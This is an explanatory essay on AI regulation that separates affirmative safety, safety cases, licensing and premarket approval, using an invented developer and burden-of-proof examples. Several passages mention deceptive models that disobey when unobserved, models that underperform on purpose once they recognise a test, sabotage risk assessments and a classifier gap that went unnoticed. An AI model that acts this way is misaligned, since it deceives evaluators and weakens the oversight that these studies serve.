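# Affirmative Safety, Safety Cases, Licensing and Premarket Approval: Four Different Requirements in AI Regulation

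## What the four ideas are, and how they get run together

Four requirements recur in debates about how governments should regulate advanced artificial intelligence: affirmative safety, safety cases, licensing and premarket approval. Affirmative safety is a rule about who must prove that a system is safe. A safety case sets out the argument that the system is safe. Licensing controls who may carry out an activity, and premarket approval is a decision that a regulator must make before a product is released. Regulators of nuclear reactors, medicines and aircraft have combined these tools in various ways for decades, but people discussing AI often treat them as a single requirement.

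Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, combined several of these ideas in one remark. On May 6, 2026, he told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order under which future AI models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Hassett was reacting to Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had announced the month before. Anthropic let only a handful of large firms use Mythos because it was so good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. According to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), it was unclear whether the order would make testing mandatory.

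The words "proven safe" imply a burden of proof, and the comparison with drugs suggests that it falls on the maker, since drug companies run the trials and the FDA judges them. The word "after" implies a gate, a point at which a developer must stop until someone decides or a waiting period ends. The mention of the FDA also suggests something Hassett did not spell out, a standing agency that grants permissions, attaches conditions to them and can revoke them. A legislature could adopt any of these without the others. It could put the burden of proof on developers but let them release whenever they liked, or it could make them wait but require the government to show danger.

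Much of the reaction to the remark focused on the agency. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, described the remark as floating "a licensing approach". In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times that "There will not be an FDA for AI", and PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* reported this as a refusal to require formal licensing. The executive order issued between the two remarks is voluntary and, as the Cato Institute (2026) notes, its text disclaims both pre-release vetting and licensing. None of this shows whether the administration would also object to a rule that required developers to be able to prove their models safe but not to get an agency's permission.

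Some objections to these requirements apply more widely than others. On the evening of Hassett's interview, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. Her worry is about officials having discretion over particular firms, so it has little force against a burden of proof that falls on every large developer alike. According to Tech Policy Press, David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, argued that Chinese models would soon have advanced hacking abilities too, so the government should harden American systems and leave American companies unconstrained. If he is right, that counts against all four requirements, because each constrains the companies.

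Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, drew the same comparison more exactly in October 2026. In a podcast interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that a drug maker must persuade the FDA before selling anything, that doing so costs about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least as much. His comparison makes clear who has to persuade whom, and when, but leaves open whether a company would need permission to be in the business of building models and what form its evidence would have to take.

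### Four questions

Four questions pull the ideas apart.

1. *Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?* Under affirmative safety, the developer does. Lawyers call this the burden of persuasion: whoever carries it must convince the decision-maker, and loses a draw. Under the opposite rule the authority has to show that the product is dangerous, and the developer may carry on while the doubt lasts.

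2. *In what form does the developer make its argument?* A safety case is one answer: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The format entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A regulator could equally accept a checklist or a table of test scores.

3. *Who may take part at all?* Licensing settles this. A license is official permission for a person, firm, site or activity. It comes with conditions, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it.

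4. *Must anyone wait for a decision before release?* Under premarket approval, yes: a particular product may not go out until a decision-maker has said so. A notify-and-wait rule is a weaker gate, at which the product may go ahead after a fixed period unless the authority steps in. Under self-certification the maker declares for itself that the product meets the rules, and waits for nobody.

### Models, evaluations and thresholds

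The proposals mostly concern frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frontier AI in similarly broad terms, as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". A regulator would need a more precise definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

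Lawmakers have tended to identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), while a Biden-era US executive order, no longer in force, set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations will always be above the European threshold, but a definition tied to the state of the art would stop covering it once newer models were far enough ahead. Conversely, a small model that performs very well for its size can count as frontier by its test results while falling below both computing thresholds.

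A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a practice network or talk a novice through a laboratory procedure. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, had carried out 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were not yet public, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*. Developers gave the center access under voluntary agreements. These evaluations measure ability, not risk, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A model that can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen adds substantial risk if anyone can download it, and much less if the developer vets its users.

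A risk threshold is a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives illustrative figures of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. The figures have no time period, which a real rule would need, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from the same risk per model. Developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a defined level of capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes these thresholds as stand-ins for risk thresholds. The substitution is understandable, because tests can give at least a rough idea of whether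 a model has reached a capability threshold, but there is no agreed method for calculating a chance of misuse as small as 1 in 100,000.

Rules also differ in when they apply. Liability law applies after harm, when an injured person sues and a court decides whether the developer must pay. A duty to test, hold a permit or wait before proceeding applies before harm, so licensing and premarket approval always do. Affirmative safety can apply at either stage. A legislature could require a developer to prove safety to a regulator in advance, or to prove in court after an accident that its precautions had been good enough.

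Anyone writing rules to prevent harm has to do so while the scientific evidence is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early, which may produce useless rules, and waiting, which may allow serious harm. Inconclusive evidence may be only an occasional problem with a mature technology, but it is close to the normal condition with frontier models. The rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive may therefore decide a large share of cases.

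### One release under four rules

Suppose a company called Larkfield has finished training a frontier model and plans to release it on Monday. Its evaluations are reassuring except in biology. In one trial, novices using the model did no better at planning a dangerous experiment than novices using a search engine. In a second, smaller trial, the novices using the model did somewhat better. Nobody can say with confidence whether releasing the model would push the risk of a biological attack above an acceptable limit.

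Under affirmative safety alone, a developer must be able to show that its release keeps this risk below a set threshold, but it does not have to file documents, get a permit or wait. Larkfield can release on Monday. If the regulator opens an inquiry on Tuesday, Larkfield loses, because its two trials do not settle whether the risk is below the threshold. It may have to pay a fine or withdraw the model. Its managers can see this coming and may well decide to run a third, larger trial first, in which case the delay is their own decision.

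If a safety case is the only requirement, Larkfield must write an argument that its model is safe. The main claim might be that the model, offered as a chat service with filters against misuse, gives a novice no meaningful help toward a biological weapon. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the filters stop most dangerous requests and that people who get around them gain little, each tied to its evidence. Writing the argument has some value by itself, because anyone claiming that people gain little has to account for the second trial. But the requirement carries no penalty for a poor argument, so Larkfield can file a weak safety case and release the model within days.

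Under a licensing rule, an authority would have reviewed Larkfield's security, staff and finances long ago and given it permission to train and offer models above a certain size. Nobody would examine the new model in particular, and the two biology trials would matter only if a condition of the license covered them. The rule would stop a rival without a license from releasing a model of that size, even a harmless one.

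Of the four, only premarket approval stops Larkfield from releasing the model on Monday whatever it has done beforehand. Once Larkfield submits the model, what the agency must do with the mixed results depends on who has the burden of proof, which the approval rule does not specify. If the statute requires the agency to approve any model it cannot show to be dangerous, the agency must approve this one, and Larkfield releases it some months late on the same evidence it had at the start. If the statute requires the company to show that the model is safe, the agency must refuse. This second version combines approval with affirmative safety, and it is what Hassett and Hinton had in mind when they spoke of drugs.

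### Broader definitions in use

Usage is not settled, and some well-known definitions join what the four questions separate. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) defines "approval regulation" as regulation that combines "experimental minima with government licensure" and makes the license depend, partly or fully, on the experiments. The minima are the least testing an applicant must do. The term therefore covers both a duty to produce evidence and an official permission. It fairly describes how the FDA handles drugs, and Carpenter asks whether that whole combination suits frontier AI. Applying his conclusion to testing alone, or to licensing alone, requires further argument.

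The word "license" has a very wide meaning in American administrative law. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions, defines it to include an agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption "or other form of permission" (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). Premarket approval is a kind of licensing under this definition. An FDA drug approval is a license, and so would be an agency's approval of Larkfield's single model. But the definition was written for that statute, and it covers both a one-time decision about a product and a continuing permission to operate. If "licensing" is read this broadly, a promise of no licensing for AI would rule out even an official register of developers.

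"Affirmative safety" also entered AI policy combined with other requirements. Wasil and colleagues, whose 2024 paper popularized the phrase there, defined it as "a proactive case that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds", and also wrote of "affirmative safety cases". They wanted developers to present the evidence before building or deploying a high-risk system, which adds a gate. Their central principle is only a burden of proof, under which the developer must supply positive evidence of safety and the absence of clear evidence of danger is not enough. They describe at length the kinds of evidence a case could include, from a model's outputs and internal workings to the company's emergency plans, but say much less about how the argument should fit together, which matters most to engineers in the safety-case tradition.

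The ideas also get run together in measurement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades how well prepared jurisdictions are, has a single indicator for whether "deployment approval, licensing or filing requirements" apply to high-risk or frontier systems. A jurisdiction would meet it whether Larkfield only had to file a form or had to wait for a regulator's approval.

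## Affirmative safety: who carries the burden of proof

People who agree that AI developers should carry "the burden of proof" may still want quite different rules, because the phrase can mean three things. The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of production determines who must gather and submit the evidence. The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. How much affirmative safety changes in practice depends on the standard of proof attached to it.

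### Persuading, producing and how much is enough

*Proving the offence*, an enforcement guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes two burdens in English criminal law. The "legal burden" is the duty to persuade, and the "evidential burden" is the duty to bring enough evidence to make a point worth considering. Green and Moody (2021), in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*, give self-defense as an example of the two falling on different parties. Someone on trial for assault must bring some evidence of having acted in self-defense, and the prosecution must then disprove it to the criminal standard.

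The burden of persuasion matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, an American family challenged a school system over the education it owed their son, who had learning disabilities. The administrative judge first ruled against the family. A federal court then held that the school system carried the burden of persuasion and sent the case back. This time the judge ruled for the family, stressing that the evidence was truly balanced, according to Quimbee's *Schaffer v. Weast*. An appeals court reversed that outcome. Congress had never explicitly stated who carried the burden at such hearings, as the Supreme Court noted in its opinion, reproduced by Wrightslaw. The Court eventually put the burden on whichever side brings the challenge.

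A law on frontier AI could place the burden of production on one party and the burden of persuasion on the other. It could require developers to hand over every test result but leave the regulator to prove danger. It could also have a government laboratory run the tests, with the developer losing if the results were inconclusive. Writers do not always make clear which burden they mean. The economics paper *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* uses "burden of proof" for what textbooks call the burden of production, and acknowledges that the line between a burden and a required level of confidence is blurry.

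### The 2024 proposal

Under the proposal by Wasil and colleagues, regulators choose the categories of risk and set an acceptable threshold for each, and developers have to show that their activities stay below every threshold. An illustrative table gives placeholder figures for eight categories. The strictest threshold, 1 in 100,000, applies to biological weapons, cyberattacks, other major threats to national security and loss of human control over AI. The threshold is 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination and large-scale misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power and for an economic shock. By contrast, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and leaves the acceptable level of risk open.

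Developers could draw on three kinds of technical evidence. Behavioral evidence comes from a model's outputs and is stronger when the tests are more numerous, varied and adversarial. Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. In one suggested test, the developer receives perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which were trained to disobey when they infer that nobody is watching. All the models behave identically on the chosen inputs, so the developer must identify the deceptive ones using only tools that examine their internal workings. Developmental evidence comes from the way the model was built, ideally with mathematical guarantees.

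Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that little of this was ready in 2024. Models were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model would report its beliefs accurately.

Operational evidence is about the company. A developer might show that outsiders could not easily steal its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), that its staff raise safety concerns and managers act on them, and that it could shut a model down in an emergency. The paper uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of how to assess safety culture. The agency's visiting teams observe work at nuclear plants, interview staff and review past decisions.

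To explain why this positive evidence is needed, the paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger. Earlier flights had survived unexpected erosion in the rocket joints, but Feynman argued that their survival was no assurance about the next flight while nobody fully understood the erosion. Similarly, the absence of a disaster so far is little assurance about a model that nobody fully understands.

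The proposal also combines this burden of proof with a gate and discussion of safety cases. The gate could stop a company before training, well before any release. Near the end of the paper, Wasil and colleagues endorse a passage in the NIST framework under which work on a system should stop while its risks are unacceptable, and they add that a regulatory body would ideally review the evidence. But a court could apply the burden of proof a year after release, without a gate, a safety case or a regulator's review. So an objection to delay applies to the gate but not to the burden of proof.

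### Where the line falls

A threshold such as 1 in 100,000 carries a judgment about what is at stake, and some simple arithmetic brings the judgment out. Let a release bring a benefit B if the model is safe and a loss H if it is dangerous, and let p be the chance, on the evidence so far, that it is dangerous. Holding the model back brings nothing either way. On average, release then yields (1 − p) × B in benefit and p × H in loss. It is worthwhile only if the benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

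p < B / (B + H)

The limit is 1% if the loss would be 99 times the benefit, and 10% if it would be nine times the benefit. A limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense under this formula if the loss would be 99,999 times the benefit. The formula is crude because it treats danger as all or nothing and ignores the option of waiting for one more test, which is often sensible when the test is cheap.

The formula does not include burdens of proof. To show what they add, the table gives the number of models that each of three rules would block in an invented batch of 100, assuming everyone agrees on p for each model. Sixty models have a p under 1%, five between 1% and 2%, thirty between 2% and 50%, and five above 50%.

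| Chance of danger (p) | Models | Developer must show p under 1% | Regulator must show p over 2% | Regulator must show p over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% to 2% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% to 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Over 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total blocked** | 100 | **40** | **35** | **5** |

Two of these rules put the burden on the regulator, and the numbers of models they block differ by 30. The rule that puts the burden on the developer differs from the stricter of those two by only five models. If the developer had to show only that p was under 50%, the rule would block five models, the same five that a regulator could block by showing that p was over 50%. A politician who promises to put the burden of proof on AI companies has therefore promised very little without also stating the standard of proof.

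Most of the expected loss also depends on the choice of standard. Suppose the loss H is still 99 times the benefit B, and each of the 30 models in the middle band has a 10% chance of being dangerous. About 27 of them will be safe and three dangerous, so releasing all 30 would bring 27B in benefit and 297B in loss. Releasing the five models between 1% and 2% would bring an average net loss of only about 0.5B each. If H really is that large, requiring a regulator to prove a danger greater than 50% would be ruinous, while requiring proof of a danger greater than 2% would be tolerable. The 2% standard would still keep about 27 safe models off the market, which is a real loss to the people who would have used them.

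### Who has a reason to look

The example assumed that everyone knows p. In practice someone has to find it out, so it matters who carries the burden of proof, even when the standard stays the same. If a regulator must show that p is over 2% but can get adequate evidence on only 20 of those 35 models, the other 15 are released. If the developer must show that p is 2% or less, missing evidence blocks the release.

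Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor's choice of null hypothesis determines who carries the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is the default assumption, which the auditor abandons only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the default is that a system complies with the rules, its provider has no incentive to disclose anything, because the default stands unless evidence overturns it, whereas if the default is that the system does not comply, the provider has a strong incentive to supply evidence that it does.

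Suppose a developer has a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, and could run a trial that a safe model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. The model has about a 91% chance of passing. If it passes, p falls to about 0.6%, and if it fails, p rises to about 49%. A developer who must show that p is under 1% cannot release the model today and will almost certainly run the trial. If the regulator instead had to show that p is over 50%, the developer could release the model today, and could still release it after a failed trial because 49% is below the standard. The developer would then have nothing to gain from the trial, and a failure could leave it with an embarrassing record.

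New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, has a version of this problem. According to Cen and Alur, the law requires bias audits to be "statistically significant" but doesn't state the null hypothesis. If auditors presume that a hiring tool is fair, employers benefit from releasing as little historical data as possible. Such an audit also cannot confirm fairness, because statistical significance applies only to rejecting the default. Finding no significant bias in a small sample is weak evidence of fairness, because a small sample can easily miss real bias. Likewise, a laboratory's report of "no evidence" of dangerous capabilities after a brief test is weak evidence that the capabilities are absent.

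A separate duty to disclose would fix some of this without moving the burden of persuasion. It works best for evidence that already exists and helps much less when nobody has run the relevant trial, unless the regulator knows enough to specify that trial and require it.

### A burden with nothing else attached

Britain has placed a burden of this kind on employers since 1974. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act requires them to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". If a case reaches court, *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974) requires the accused employer to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable. Section 40 does not require a license, approval or any document, but an employer may later have to justify its precautions to a jury.

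The prosecution must first prove that the employer owed a duty and exposed people to a risk, though nobody need have been hurt. According to the law-report summary *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), prosecutors need not identify specific breaches. To avoid conviction, the employer must then persuade the jury on the balance of probabilities, the "more likely than not" standard of civil cases, that any further precaution would have taken far more money, time or trouble than the risk justified. HSE still advises prosecutors to bring their own evidence of what the employer could have done, partly because they may not be able to do so after closing their case.

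Lawmakers can add this burden to other requirements. The official notes to section 40 list regulations that apply it, including the 2015 safety case rules for offshore oil and gas installations and the 2010 rules on licenses for train drivers. Section 40 also applies in ordinary workplace prosecutions, where no safety case or license is needed.

Section 40 raises a question of fairness because it allows a jury to convict an employer while still unsure whether the employer could have done more. Harold Walker, the minister who defended it in Parliament in 1975, refused to move the burden to the prosecution. He argued that defendants would already have considered what precautions were practicable, since the Act obliged them to (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*). Judges later had to decide whether the section was compatible with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention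 on Human Rights, and at first they disagreed. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* describes a lower-court ruling, HSE v Klockner, in which Judge Robertshaw rejected the reversed burden of proof. The judge held that failing to take reasonable steps was the "very essence and substance" of the offense, so the prosecution ought to prove it.

The appeal judges reached the opposite conclusion in 2002, in R v Davies, after a reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor to death. The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) summarizes their reasons. People who choose to run a business in a regulated field must be taken to accept its controls. The prosecution still has to prove the duty and the risk. The employer knows the facts about its precautions, and in complicated cases it may be the only one with the relevant expertise. If the prosecution had to disprove the defense, the trial would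 focus on what the authority thought the employer should have done, when Parliament wanted it to focus on what the employer did. The defendant also did not face prison.

That last reason no longer holds, because individuals can now be imprisoned for up to two years. The House of Lords nevertheless approved Davies in R v Chargot in 2008. Lord Hope, quoted in *Don’t mention rights* (2008), compared two earlier cases. A full burden of persuasion was unfair to a person caught carrying drugs, who might have no idea what was in the bag. It was acceptable for traders in branded goods, who could reasonably be expected to check where their stock came from. Lord Hope put employers in the same category as the traders.

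The challenge returned in 2021, in a case about a nursing home resident who died of burns from scalding bath water. The company's counsel argued that the safety regulator now had ample powers to investigate, that expert witnesses appeared on both sides in virtually every such case, and that prosecutors manage to prove dangerous driving without any reversal of the burden. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. It held that Chargot bound it, so it had little need to answer each argument, and it saw nothing disproportionate in section 40. Courts have not upheld every reversal, however. HSE notes that in 2007 judges narrowed a similar provision in the Official Secrets Act, so that the accused had only to produce some evidence.

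Several of the reasons in Davies also apply to AI companies, which chose the business, hold the test results, and employ many of the people who understand the models. The reasons apply best if the developer has to prove the same thing as the employer, that it took every reasonable precaution. Larkfield, the invented company with two conflicting biology trials, knows what a third trial would have cost and why it did not run one, but it does not know whether its model pushes the risk of a biological attack above 1 in 100,000, and perhaps nobody does. A company's superior knowledge is a weaker reason to place the burden on it when it knows little more than the regulator. Defenders of the burden then have to rely on the other reasons, above all that the company chose to take the risk. However, the objections to section 40 rest on the threat of criminal conviction, so they would be much weaker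 against a rule that merely let a regulator order a model off the market.

### Does the rule amount to a ban?

The best-known objection to affirmative safety for AI is that nobody can prove an AI system safe, so a rule requiring proof amounts to a ban. People debated this argument at length in 2023 on an online forum for AI safety. The opening post complained that some evaluators treated a model as safe by default until their tests found a danger. It proposed that developers carry the burden of proof, that a government body review their evidence, and that developers might have to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt.

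A critic replied that the obvious reading of this proposal was a ban on all AI development. The critic argued that requiring proof of safety would make sense if people already knew that some types of model were safe and wanted developers to stick to those, but that they did not know this. If officials softened the rule to avoid a ban, the critic expected companies either to file thousands of pages that only a large compliance department could write, or to prove something narrow and irrelevant, such as that a model never utters a slur. The proposer answered that a burden on developers was very different from a ban, but admitted that nobody yet had a concrete account of what evidence would be enough.

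Most of this concerns the standard of proof. Developers may well be unable to prove safety "beyond reasonable doubt", in which case the rule would block every model. If the standard were p under 1%, 60 of the 100 models in the example would pass. Another participant in the debate suggested the term "burden of evidence", since developers cannot prove that a model is safe but can present the results of serious attempts to break it. The worry that developers will prove something trivial concerns what they must show, which is why Wasil and colleagues would have regulators define the risk categories.

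The objection is partly right. If tests are too poor to distinguish a model with a 0.1% chance of danger from one with a 20% chance, no developer can show that the chance is under 1%, and no regulator can show that it is over 2%. Putting the burden on developers would then amount to a ban until the tests improved. But putting it on the regulator would allow every release, so the objection does not settle which rule is better.

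The answer depends on the stakes. If the four bands in the invented example have average chances of danger of 0.5%, 1.5%, 10% and 75%, about seven of the 100 models are dangerous. If the tests cannot separate them, each model has a roughly 7% chance of being dangerous. When the loss is 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1%, so blocking all the models is better than releasing them all. When the loss is nine times the benefit, the limit is 10%, so releasing them all is better. People who reject affirmative safety because it would stop everything are often assuming, without saying so, that the possible losses are moderate.

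Two reports from Anthropic provide some evidence on whether developers can make a showing short of proof. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and agreed with it. Anthropic's report of February 2026 argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, but METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

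METR judged the company's argument, and the risk could be low even if the argument for it is weak. Under affirmative safety, the company would still fail the requirement. Under a rule that required proof of danger, METR's finding would have no effect, because nobody had shown danger. The two reviews suggest that a company can either meet or miss a standard like "very low", as a usable standard requires. But these are only two voluntary exercises by a single company, and "very low" is much vaguer than 1 in 100,000.

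Another worry in the same debate was that checking whether a model is deceptive may be harder than training it not to be, because the checker faces a capable adversary. If a law equated safety with passing a fixed set of behavioral tests, companies might lose interest in training methods that would do more good. The proposer agreed that regulators should stay flexible and accept evidence about how a developer trained its model. A burden of persuasion allows this because it specifies who must convince whom without limiting what evidence they can use.

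### When shifting the burden can be made to work

The ban objection assumes that a demanding burden drives out good developers along with bad ones. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked when a regulator can exclude every provider that breaks the requirement while keeping every provider that meets it. In their setup, the regulator sees only how a model behaves on a sample of tests, while the provider knows much more.

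A provider pays a fixed fee to enter the market and picks a "license" from a menu. A license here is a schedule that sets the maximum revenue the provider may earn based on its test results, up to an overall cap. No official decides whether the provider may operate. The regulator designs the menu so that a non-compliant provider cannot expect to earn back its fee under any schedule, while at least one schedule is profitable for a compliant provider. Non-compliant providers therefore choose to stay out. The burden of proof falls on providers because each schedule amounts to a statistical test whose default assumption is that the provider does not comply.

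In the simplest version, a provider that passes the test may earn the full cap and one that fails earns nothing. The test's chance of wrongly passing a non-compliant provider can then be no higher than the entry fee divided by the cap. One experiment used a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a ratio of 6%. A non-compliant provider with a 6% chance of passing expects to earn 15, which just covers its fee, so it gains nothing by trying. For a product that could earn $10 billion after a fee of $1 million, the permitted error rate would be 0.01%. The more a company could earn, the stricter the test or the higher the fee has to be. This method bases the standard of proof on the provider's incentives, whereas the earlier formula based it on benefit and harm to society.

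Singh and colleagues' central result is a proof that a menu of this kind exists if and only if the non-compliant cases form a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convexity means the requirement must also count a random mixture of failing models as failing.

A checklist can easily break this condition. Suppose a rule requires a service to score above 70% on each of two tests. One model scores 95% on the first test and 55% on the second, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random averages 75% on both tests and passes. The expected revenue from this mixture is the average of the expected revenues from the two models. If neither model's expected revenue covers the fee under any schedule, the mixture's doesn't either, so no menu can admit the mixture and keep out both models.

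Regulators can avoid this problem in two ways, each with a drawback. They can treat all such mixtures as failures, which excludes some providers that meet the rule as written. Or they can replace the checklist with a requirement such as a minimum weighted average score, which allows a strong score on one test to make up for a weak score on another. That may be acceptable for image recognition, but it is a bad trade-off if one of the tests measures help with biological weapons.

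In an experiment with bird photographs, the scheme distinguished a compliant image classifier from a noncompliant one. The training pictures mostly showed waterbirds against water, and the noncompliant classifier often relied on the background. The compliant classifier's training made it less prone to do this. As test results accumulated, the compliant provider's permitted revenue rose to the cap of 250, while the noncompliant provider never recovered its fee of 15.

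Frontier models are a much harder case because a regulator cannot sample catastrophes the way it can sample thousands of bird pictures. It would have to test for a proxy instead. The scheme also assumes that providers respond rationally to expected revenue. A company that gives its model away has no revenue to cap, and one that badly wants to be first may accept losing the fee.

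## Safety cases: a format for arguing that a system is safe enough

A developer that has to prove its model safe can set out the proof as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model and how. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply the system meets it. The evidence supports the smallest claims, and may include test results, expert judgments and records of company procedures.

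Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The most common convention is Goal Structuring Notation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites evidence from 2014 indicating that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

A developer can argue in several ways that a frontier AI model is safe enough. It can argue that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent the model from doing serious harm (a control argument), or that the model could do serious harm but reliably does not (a trustworthiness argument). In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems that have checked the model. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use inability arguments, because in 2024 nobody had well-established methods for supporting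 the others. They also expected inability arguments to stop working as models became more capable.

### A short inability case, step by step

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with two conflicting biology trials, has now run a third, larger trial and wants to argue that its model is not capable enough to bring about a biological attack. The argument below shows how the parts of a safety case fit together. It adapts the structure of a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and the trial results are invented.

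Larkfield's safety case begins with its scope. Anyone with a free account can use the model through a chat service, and the company keeps the weights private. Models often become more capable after release, as users find better prompts and developers add tools and training. Larkfield therefore allows for one year of improvement in prompting and tools, and for extra training that uses up to a tenth of the computing power used to train the original model. Beyond either limit, the case lapses and the company must write a new one.

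Its objective is to keep the chance that the model causes a biological attack with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. Buhl and colleagues use the same figure for catastrophic events of any kind. If ten people a year seriously attempted such an attack with the model's help, the model could add no more than 1 in 100 million to each person's chance of success. No trial can measure a number that small, so Larkfield needs claims that it can test:

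1. The model could add to this risk mainly by helping novices, because trained biologists have little need of it. The evidence is a report on the possible routes to harm, which outside experts have checked.
2. The added risk stays below the objective if the model raises the share of novices who can write a workable plan by less than 15 percentage points, because planning is only one of several obstacles. The evidence is a recorded consultation with named biosecurity experts.
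3. The model's effect today is smaller than 15 points. In the third trial, 12 of 100 novices who used the model wrote a workable plan, against 11 of 100 who used a search engine.
4. The effect will remain smaller than 15 points for as long as the scope lasts. The evidence is a forecast of how much better prompts, tools and extra training will help.

Larkfield ran the trial with the model's safety filters switched off, because an inability argument is about what the model can do when nothing stops it. The observed gain was one point, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points worse to 10 points better. The result is evidence against a gain of 15 points, but it doesn't show that the gain is zero. The upper end of the interval is only about five points below 15, so the forecast has to show that a year of better prompting and tools, plus the extra training,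 will add less than that. Larkfield also has to account for its earlier, smaller trial, in which novices with the model did somewhat better.

The case depends on several assumptions that could be wrong. If the model helps trained biologists more than novices, the company tested the wrong people. The weakest assumption is probably the experts' judgment about the 15-point limit. Nobody has data connecting a score on a planning exercise to a risk of 1 in 10 million, so a reader can accept every trial result and still reject the conclusion.

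The model might also have recognized that it was being tested and done worse on purpose, in which case the trial's results would understate its ability. METR (2026) raised a related concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, saying that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the company's assessment of its behavior. The safety case would not apply if someone stole the weights, since the thieves could train the model as much as they liked.

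A gain of 25 points in the third trial would have forced Larkfield to switch to a control argument and claim that its filters stop dangerous requests. That argument is vulnerable because filters can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, related to chemical and biological weapons.

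### Checklists, test results, model cards and frameworks

Without the experts' judgment about the 15-point limit, Larkfield's document would contain only test results. Readers would see that 12 novices succeeded with the model and 11 without it, but they would have to decide for themselves whether that was reassuring.

A checklist might cover whether the company ran a trial with novices, consulted outside experts and installed filters. Larkfield could tick every box even if the trial had gone badly. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case concerns outcomes, so the developer must argue that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and following a design standard or a testing procedure is not enough.

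Model cards, also called system cards, come closer to a safety case. Developers publish them with new models to describe the training, the test results and the known limits. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already make inability arguments. But readers usually have to work out for themselves why a given score is low enough, and under what conditions it no longer would be.

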